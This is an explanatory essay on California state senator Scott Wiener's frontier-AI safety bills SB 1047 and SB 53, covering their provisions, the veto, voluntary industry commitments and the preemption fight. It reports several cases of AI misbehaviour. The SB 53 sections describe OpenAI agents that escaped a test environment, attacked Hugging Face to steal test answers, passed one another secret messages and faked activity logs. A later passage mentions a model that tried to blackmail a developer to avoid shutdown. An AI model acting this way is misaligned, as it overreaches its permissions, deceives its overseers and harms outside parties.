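# Scott Wiener's public arguments for regulating frontier AI

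## Scott Wiener and his two AI safety bills

Scott Wiener is a Democratic politician from San Francisco who wrote the first major US state law on the safety of frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and developers train them with very large amounts of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill on the subject, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, into law exactly a year later.

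Both bills deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for example from a biological weapon built with a model's help or an attack on critical infrastructure. They do not cover discrimination, deepfakes or lost jobs. Critics objected to these omissions in 2024, and Wiener replied that other bills before the legislature covered many of those problems (Kohler, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, 2024).

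Wiener trained as a lawyer and sat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before he entered the state Senate in December 2016. He is best known for his housing bills. He also wrote California's 2018 net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic, and he often cites it as a case where the state acted and Congress did not. In November 2026 San Francisco's voters chose him to succeed Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, in the US House of Representatives. He defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He takes his seat in January 2027 as a freshman in the Democratic majority. That majority appears ready to regulate AI nationally, according to Pho's *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (2026).

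### How he came to the subject

Wiener described how he came to work on AI safety in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview that two law scholars recorded for the legal site Lawfare a few weeks after SB 53 became law. A few years earlier, he said, people he trusted at AI companies and start-ups had asked him to talk about AI safety. He went to dinners and salons where researchers described what they were building and what worried them. They thought that too little was happening and that everyone was relying on non-binding pledges, like those leading developers made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

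In September 2023 Wiener published an "intent bill", which outlines a legislator's plans for the public but contains no working rules. He says he texted the link to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to hate it, and heard almost nothing back. He then circulated a draft of the full bill, and some of those who found it reasonable later opposed it.

He told this story in response to a charge, raised by Frazier, that he had drafted SB 1047 behind closed doors and listened to only one side. His word is the only evidence for the private messages, but the outline was public about five months before he introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. He says the bill then drew almost no response for three months, until a few large Twitter accounts attacked it and the fight began.

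### SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold counts every operation in the training run, regardless of how fast the machines are. The bill defined a large computing cluster as one with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

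The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill covered other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

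Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it commercially. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

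The shutdown rule particularly worried people who work with open models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener amended the bill so that the rule applied only to models in the developer's control.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill, and could have sued for damages or asked a court to order a developer to stop. If a violation had caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The court would have decided whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", and could have compared the developer's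 protocol with those of its competitors. Earlier drafts were harsher, requiring "reasonable assurance" and including criminal penalties for perjury. Kohler reports that some advocates thought the amendments had weakened the bill.

Two other provisions survived after the bill failed. One protected employees who reported a dangerous model to the state, even if their employer had broken no law. The other was a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and others who cannot afford their own.

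The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved that version the next day by 30 to 9. By then Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, Anthropic had offered measured support, and members of Congress including Pelosi had criticised it.

### The veto and the working group

Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size, regardless of where they were used. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). An override would have needed two-thirds of both houses, but the bill had passed the 80-member Assembly with only 48 votes.

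After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to propose rules he could accept. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047, and Wiener says two of the three leaders opposed it.

The group's final report, dated 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular legislation but recommended an approach under the slogan "trust, but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with twelve co-authors, explains the reasoning. A government that regulates AI too early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under this approach, the state lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical knowledge, but it makes them disclose the evidence and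 gives public bodies the means to check it. Cuéllar is one of the report's co-authors, so the account is sympathetic.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the group had finished. The bill contained the two least controversial pieces of the old one, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and the Senate passed it in that form on 28 May. In July he added the disclosure and reporting rules, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly passed the expanded bill on 12 September with 59 votes in favour. The Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

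### SB 53

The statute, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations, now counting later fine-tuning, and replaces the $100 million test with a revenue test. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply to these larger companies. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold, but the revenue test keeps the heavier duties off the small ones.

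A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, security against theft of unreleased models, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

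The statute differs on two points from what Wiener told Frazier and colleagues. He said that a company with no safety policy could admit it and face the embarrassment, but the statute requires large developers to have a framework, and the state can fine them for breaking their own. He also said that companies under $500 million would publish a shorter version of their policies, but smaller frontier developers need not publish a framework in any form. They must publish basic information about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

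Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model, tampering with one, or loss of control over one, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and the statute sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the catastrophic risk.

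In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the episode did not meet the reporting threshold. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener responded that Newsom should have gone with the original bill, SB 1047. He has a point, at least about the text. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, and demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

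The whistleblower section also shrank. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that it was valuable because it protected people who report a danger even when no one has broken the law. His July version covered employees and contractors. The enacted version covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, faults the late amendments for narrowing the coverage. An engineer on another team who finds something dangerous but lawful does not get the new protection, though older law still protects reports of violations.

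CalCompute survives as a plan. A consortium is to design it by January 2027, and even that depends on the legislature finding the money.

Wiener calls SB 1047 "a liability law" that "didn't fly" and SB 53 "a transparency law". Under SB 1047, a developer that skipped its safety testing could have been held liable in court when something went wrong. SB 53 lets the developer choose its precautions but requires it to publish them. The labels fit, except that SB 53 also allows fines for a company that ignores its published framework. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, and they are small, at no more than $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. SB 53 has neither SB 1047's compulsory audit nor its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*,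 found that California still had no binding standard for a frontier model to meet before release. Ziosi notes that New York and Illinois have nonetheless adopted frameworks similar to SB 53.

Wiener makes four arguments for the two bills. First, he argues that the companies have already promised to test their models, so a law holding them to their word is only a "commonsense measure", as he called SB 1047 in ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Second, lawmakers were slow to act on social media, and he does not want them to repeat the pattern of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands", a remark quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Third, he would prefer a strong national law, even one that overrode California's (known as preemption), but he thinks the state should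 act until Congress does. Fourth, he says that "light touch" rules, which require no licence or prior approval and cover only the largest developers, do not harm innovation.

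## Turning companies' voluntary promises into law

Wiener argues that the law should require leading AI developers to test their models for severe risks, as they have already publicly promised to do. In his view, nobody can enforce those promises, and outsiders cannot see who keeps them. A law would require nothing new of companies that meant what they said, and it would hold the others to the same standard.

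Wiener was already making the second point in February 2024, about two weeks after he introduced SB 1047. Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, asked him why companies that already limited their models needed regulation. Wiener answered, "We don't exactly know what the companies are doing." He said some took safety less seriously than others, and mentioned a large corporation, which he would not name, whose safety protocols had caused concern.

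By August the bill had powerful opponents, and Wiener relied more on the companies' own promises to defend it. He said in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024) that the bill did "nothing more" than ask the largest labs to do what they had committed to doing. When Frazier raised the complaint that nobody can prove a model safe, Wiener replied that the bill asked for reasonable testing, which the labs "all say they're doing".

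Wiener kept making this argument after the veto. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a September 2025 release from his office, described SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". His 2026 campaign platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, uses the line "It's past time to put those promises into law" to support minimum safety standards and independent checks. He has thus used the same promises to justify three quite different sets of rules.

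### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to have both their own staff and outside experts "red-team" each major new model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computer systems, or copy itself. The companies also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy) and to publish the results of their safety evaluations. Other commitments, such as labelling AI-generated images, have little to do with Wiener's bills. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market.

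Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). White House chief of staff Jeff Zients acknowledged that the agreements defined no recourse against a company that broke them, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*.

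The July text also supports Wiener's case. The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. The signatories knew a law was supposed to follow, although they may have expected it from Congress.

The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the same day the California Senate first passed SB 1047. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would name the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop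 or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, taking advice from governments "as appropriate".

The table compares these promises with the two bills.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe risks | Red-teaming for major releases | Risk assessment, including before release | Compulsory before release | As the company's own framework provides |
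| Written safety policy | None | Published framework | Published protocol, with redactions | Published framework, with redactions |
| Holding back a dangerous model | None | If risks exceed the company's own thresholds | If the risk is "unreasonable" | Only if the framework provides for it |
| Security of unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Yes | As the framework provides |
| Outside checks | Outside red-teamers | "As appropriate" | Annual compliance audit | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part |
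| Ability to shut a model down | None | None | Yes | None |
| Incident reports | General information sharing | General information sharing | To the state within 72 hours | To the state within 15 days, for a narrow class of incidents |
| Enforcement | None | None | Damages, court orders and penalties tied to computing cost | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Wiener's claim that SB 1047 asked for "nothing more" than companies had promised was fair for the core of the bill. The companies had promised to test their models, write a safety policy, protect their model weights and withhold any model they could not make safe. But no company had promised an annual audit, a shutdown capability or a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill's final text also required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, which was in neither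 set of promises.

SB 1047 would also have let a court penalize a company if it disagreed with the company's judgment of which risks are intolerable, a judgment the Seoul commitments leave to the company. Wiener later called SB 1047 "a liability law", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it asked "nothing more" of companies than they had promised, since the promises carried no liability.

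He had a partial answer to this. He told Frazier and colleagues in 2024 that people could already sue developers, and that this liability was "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill. Kohler and Klaus (2024) make the point more carefully in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. Tort law, under which people sue for harm done to them, already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the bill would mostly have clarified an existing duty. They add, however, that it would have given the state wider powers against companies that refused to test. Wiener could accurately have said that the bill asked companies to keep their promises and gave California the means to check and compel them. That goes well beyond his phrase "nothing more", and it is a better argument because he had objected to promises that lacked those means.

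SB 53, by contrast, requires less than companies promised in Seoul. It makes the promise to publish a framework binding, but leaves out the most serious promise, to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot control. The law binds a company to that promise only if the company has written it into its own framework.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

The broadest evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani graded 16 signatories on their public disclosures, using a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

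A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection. The company may still have guarded its models, since it has good reasons to keep some details of its security private. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their word, but much better evidence for Wiener's other claim, that outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept it.

A dispute over Google shows the same difficulty. In March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests. It explained the omission by calling the release experimental, and published a report weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security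 Institute, had examined the model.

Both sides could cite the text, because the Seoul signatories promised "public transparency" about how they carried out their commitments but set no deadline and made an exception for sensitive commercial information. No one had the authority to settle the dispute. SB 53 would have narrowed it, because a large developer must now publish its summary no later than the day it deploys a new model. Google could still have argued about the word "deploy", which the law defines to exclude giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it.

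The California Legislature wrote the same reasoning into the opening findings of its statute, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Lawmakers accept that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but add that not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public.

### Whether SB 53 binds them

In 2025, Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that under SB 53, a company without a safety policy could simply admit it. This made the bill sound weaker than it is, because a large developer without a policy would be breaking the law even if it admitted having none. The misunderstanding comes from an analysis for a California Assembly committee, which described the bill as asking developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

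He was more accurate about the contents of a framework, though. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics that a framework must cover. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it could probably satisfy the law by writing that it uses very few. The law holds a company to its current framework, but the company can weaken that framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons.

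Unlike either set of voluntary commitments, SB 53 bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Before 2026, a company that quietly skipped its own tests risked mainly its reputation. In California, it now also risks a fine if it is caught.

Violations of SB 53 are hard to detect. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) more bluntly calls the result "disclosure of intentions".

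The law's first big test came within seven months. During an internal cybersecurity test in June and July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face's servers to try to steal the test answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, Pho reported in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and publicly disclosed the attack days before OpenAI did, according to KQED.

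At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been hurt, so the clause on loss of control did not apply. The clause on deception came closer to applying, because the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI would have had to report the faked logs only if they also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

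So the public still learned about the hack from what companies chose to disclose. OpenAI let in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on its own terms. It limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The episode illustrates Wiener's second step very well, but it is awkward for him that it happened under his own law.

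SB 1047's broader reporting duty would probably have covered the incident, as Wiener argues. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, went further, telling Mission Local that the old bill could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such a loss of control. His claim is less certain, because the audits would have begun only in January 2026, about five months before the attack, and an auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its protocol might well have missed a software flaw in a test environment.

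A company can also break SB 53 without having a reportable incident. The state could seek a fine if OpenAI failed to follow its published rules for using models internally. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

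Twelve days after that hearing, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law. Scott Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors, who are sympathetic to SB 53, also concluded in their November report for Carnegie that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

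### Who benefits when a promise becomes law

Some critics of SB 1047 suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. A large company that already has a safety team can meet a new legal duty more easily than a rival that has to build a team. In August 2024, Frazier asked Wiener whether big technology companies would dominate the process of refining the bill's definitions. Wiener answered that Google and Meta were opposing the bill, which would be "an odd thing" for companies that expected to capture it.

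This is a good reply regarding those two companies, which knew their own interests and evidently expected the bill to hurt them more than it helped. It does not settle the matter for every incumbent, since Anthropic proposed amendments, Wiener accepted several, and the company ended up offering measured support. The "level playing field" of the 2025 release stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones, as intended, but it also raises costs for the careful companies' rivals. It avoids becoming a barrier to small firms mostly because of the $500 million revenue test.

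Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that Wiener's 2026 congressional campaign had more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and gets much of its funding from Anthropic. Mission Local reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave him hundreds of thousands of dollars more. Opponents criticised the support from Public First Action. Wiener replied that the group had chosen him because he was the first American legislator to get a law regulating AI passed.

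The dates partly support Wiener, because he wrote both bills before this campaign and its money cannot be the reason for them. His answer explains why the group chose him, but not whether Anthropic expects to gain from the laws he will now write in Congress. The audits and shutdown requirements he wants would also bind Anthropic, so his public demands do not yet show that the company is buying favourable treatment.

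Turning voluntary pledges into legal duties could also lead companies to word new pledges more vaguely or stop making them. SB 53 adds to this incentive because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. Minimum standards like those in Wiener's 2026 platform would reduce the problem, since vague wording could not lower a company's duties below the minimum. They would also go well beyond holding companies to promises they had already made.

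### The call for a pacing pact

Wiener had argued for two and a half years that companies' promises are not enough, but on 3 September 2026 he asked them for another voluntary commitment. He and four legislators from New York and Illinois called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. It would hold back the development of more capable models until safety work had overtaken it. Wiener did not demand a full pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download countless open models.

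The proposal fits his earlier position better than it first appears to, because independent verification directly addresses his 2024 complaint that nobody outside the companies could see what they were doing. A joint agreement also addresses a weakness of separate pledges, under which a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not. The five legislators stressed that the pact would not replace government action, and justified it by saying they expected events to move faster than legislation.

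Even so, they went further than a stopgap required, writing that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe. That is a remarkable statement from legislators who wrote three safety laws. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), the release from Wiener's office, claimed that the agreement "would require" companies to act immediately, but a voluntary pact cannot require anything of a company that declines to join. The legislators did not specify a safe pace, name a verifier or propose any consequence for a company that signed and then left, so the pact would start with the same lack of enforcement as the White House commitments in 2023.

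## The social media precedent and the case for California acting first

Wiener argues for regulating AI early mainly because of what happened with social media. "We have a long history of ignoring risks when it comes to technology," he said in Capitol Weekly's *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025), a July keynote to a Sacramento conference. He added that lawmakers had addressed social media too late, when "the horse is out of the barn".

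Wiener also argues that California should be the one to act early. He thinks Congress's record on technology shows that it will not write the rules in time. California is the industry's home, and he told Frazier and colleagues in 2024 that it was also the world's fifth-largest economy. The state had filled such gaps before. "The federal government failed around net neutrality, so we stepped in," he told Albergotti, and he said the same of data privacy, on which California passed its own law in 2018.

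### Whether social media is a good guide to AI

Congress neglected social media and also protected it. Section 230, passed in 1996 before the big platforms existed, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Albergotti suggested to Wiener that this shield probably does not cover what a language model writes. If so, AI developers already face a restraint that Facebook never did. Wiener did not dispute this, and replied that his bill would also state what developers must do before any harm occurs. That is a reasonable answer, since a lawsuit comes after the harm, but in giving it he conceded that AI starts with less legal protection than social media had.

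The comparison also assumes that early rules would have targeted the right problems. Congress did pass an early law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires a parent's consent before a website collects data from a child under 13. The platforms mostly responded by setting a minimum age of 13, and many children lied about their age. Wiener's 2026 platform proposes to ban infinite scroll and auto-play for minors, but few legislators would have thought of that in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public.

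Disclosure rules have less of this problem because legislators don't have to guess the harm in advance. The platform cites internal Facebook research that found the company's algorithm made people angrier. Much of Facebook's internal research became public only in 2021, when an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it. A social media version of SB 53, with published risk assessments and whistleblower protections, might have made such findings public years earlier. This is the strongest argument Wiener could draw from the precedent, and it supports SB 53 more than SB 1047.

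California eventually regulated social media, and then had to defend its laws in court. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against parts of two laws from 2022. One made platforms report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other made online businesses assess in writing whether their services exposed children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to express views on contested speech. In 2025 it let stand most of a later law on addictive feeds for minors.

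So lateness was not the only obstacle, as the 2022 laws would have faced the same constitutional objections if California had passed them in 2010. The rulings matter for SB 53 too, because it also makes companies publish their own risk assessments. The state could answer that these assessments concern a product's testing and security, not which opinions people may see.

Critics of early regulation draw the opposite lesson from the internet's history. In 1997 the Clinton administration adopted a policy that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation", credits that restraint for America's dominance of the internet. On this view, the policy's large benefits outweighed the harms of social media. No one can tell from this history how much of the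 internet's growth would have survived modest privacy rules, because Congress never tried them.

Wiener accepts something like his critics' argument when it applies to construction. In the Q&A after his keynote, he complained that California legislates "for the worst case scenario" and makes it impossible to do anything good. He meant the California Environmental Quality Act, which lets opponents delay housing and transit projects in court for years. An opponent of SB 1047 could have said the same about AI. Wiener could reply that a badly sited apartment block does not cause mass casualties, and that neither of his AI bills lets a private opponent sue to delay a model.

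That last difference also limits what we can learn from social media. Its harms built up over a decade, and a late law can still reduce them. Nobody can undo a biological attack, so waiting is far worse if the danger is real. But the precedent shows only how legislators behave, so evidence that the danger is real has to come from AI itself.

Two members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly that SB 1047 lacked an "evidentiary basis". By his 2025 keynote, Wiener could cite OpenAI's own "medium risk" rating for its latest model's potential to help create weapons of mass destruction, and an Anthropic model that had tried to blackmail a developer to avoid shutdown. The blackmail attempt happened in a test. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence, at least about loss of control, because the agents broke into a real company's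 servers. It also suggests that a catastrophe might follow smaller accidents, which would give legislators some warning.

### Whether Congress has failed to act

In August 2024 Wiener said that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed "no major technology regulation since computers used floppy disks", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The claim is defensible because he said "major". He was less careful in the 2025 keynote, where he said that Congress had done "literally nothing" and that there was no federal law on deepfakes or against making deepfake pornography of a 14-year-old girl.

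Seven weeks earlier, on 19 May 2025, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act. It makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not punish someone who only makes such an image, but older law on child pornography already covered images altered to show an identifiable child. The act's lead sponsor was Senator Ted Cruz, whom Wiener mocked in the same speech for trying to stop states from regulating AI.

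Wiener's 2026 platform acknowledges that Congress "has passed one narrow deepfake law", though the same page says that Congress has done "absolutely nothing" to govern AI.

His broader claim is much better supported. Congress has passed no general privacy law, no net neutrality law and no law on the safety of frontier models. In October 2026, KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal framework for AI.

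Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the industry had "incapacitated" Congress on privacy, but lobbying is only part of the explanation. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill 53 to 2. Both opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats. Pelosi, then Speaker, objected that the bill would override stronger protections in California's law, and it never reached the floor. A state that acts first gives its members of Congress a law to defend, which can make a national law harder to pass.

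### The case for leaving it to Washington

Pelosi called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed" in August 2024, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it. They wrote that the science of testing models was at an early stage and that the bill neglected present harms.

The best case for deferring to Congress is in the letter from Lofgren and Eshoo. They pointed out that a California rule on open models would not stop someone from releasing one in another state, and Californians could then download it. They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and noted that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, but that the national interest here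 was large enough for the state to give way.

The point about open models is right, but it is weaker against the bill as a whole, which covered developers doing business in California wherever they were based. Few large developers would give up that market. The promise of a federal alternative now looks less convincing. On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). More than two years later, Congress had passed nothing that replaced SB 1047.

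In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), Wiener called the eight members' letter "very odd" and "bad-faith whataboutism", and said it was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his state bills. But he agreed with his critics on the general point. He told Frazier and colleagues that he would "love for Congress to get it together", and that Congress could override California whenever it chose.

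OpenAI wrote to Wiener in 2024 that frontier models should be regulated federally, for reasons of national security and competitiveness, rather than by a "patchwork of state laws". In a later letter to Newsom, it argued that inconsistent state standards would slow American companies while Chinese companies ignored the rules. Wiener accepts that a patchwork is undesirable. He said in the keynote that California could prevent one by giving other states a template, and he dismissed the advice to wait for Washington: "if you think that's going to happen, I have a bridge to sell you."

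### Whether other states followed

Scott Wiener's office said in a September 2026 release that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act "built on SB 53". This is true of the final law, but New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener added disclosure rules to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after securing changes that brought it close to the California text.

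Illinois went further than California. Its law, SB 315, will require independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Wiener predicted in February 2026 that the audits missing from SB 53 could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If they do, California will be adopting a requirement that Illinois passed first.

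The three laws are alike enough to support Wiener's claim that California sets a standard, but companies still have to track the differences. The trade site The Paypers noted in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. A developer can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline, so the requirements overlap but don't truly conflict. Still, the strictest state in effect sets the rule for everyone, which is much of what OpenAI objected to.

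Privacy offers a longer and less flattering record. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws since California did, but most modeled theirs on Virginia's weaker law. The state laws also did not push Congress to act. *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, a 2024 Los Angeles Times editorial, expressed the hope that SB 1047 would do that for AI.

### The preemption fight

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A week later, Wiener objected that Congress normally overrides state laws when it passes comprehensive rules of its own, and this time it had offered none. SB 53 follows the same principle. It stops California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but puts state rules in their place.

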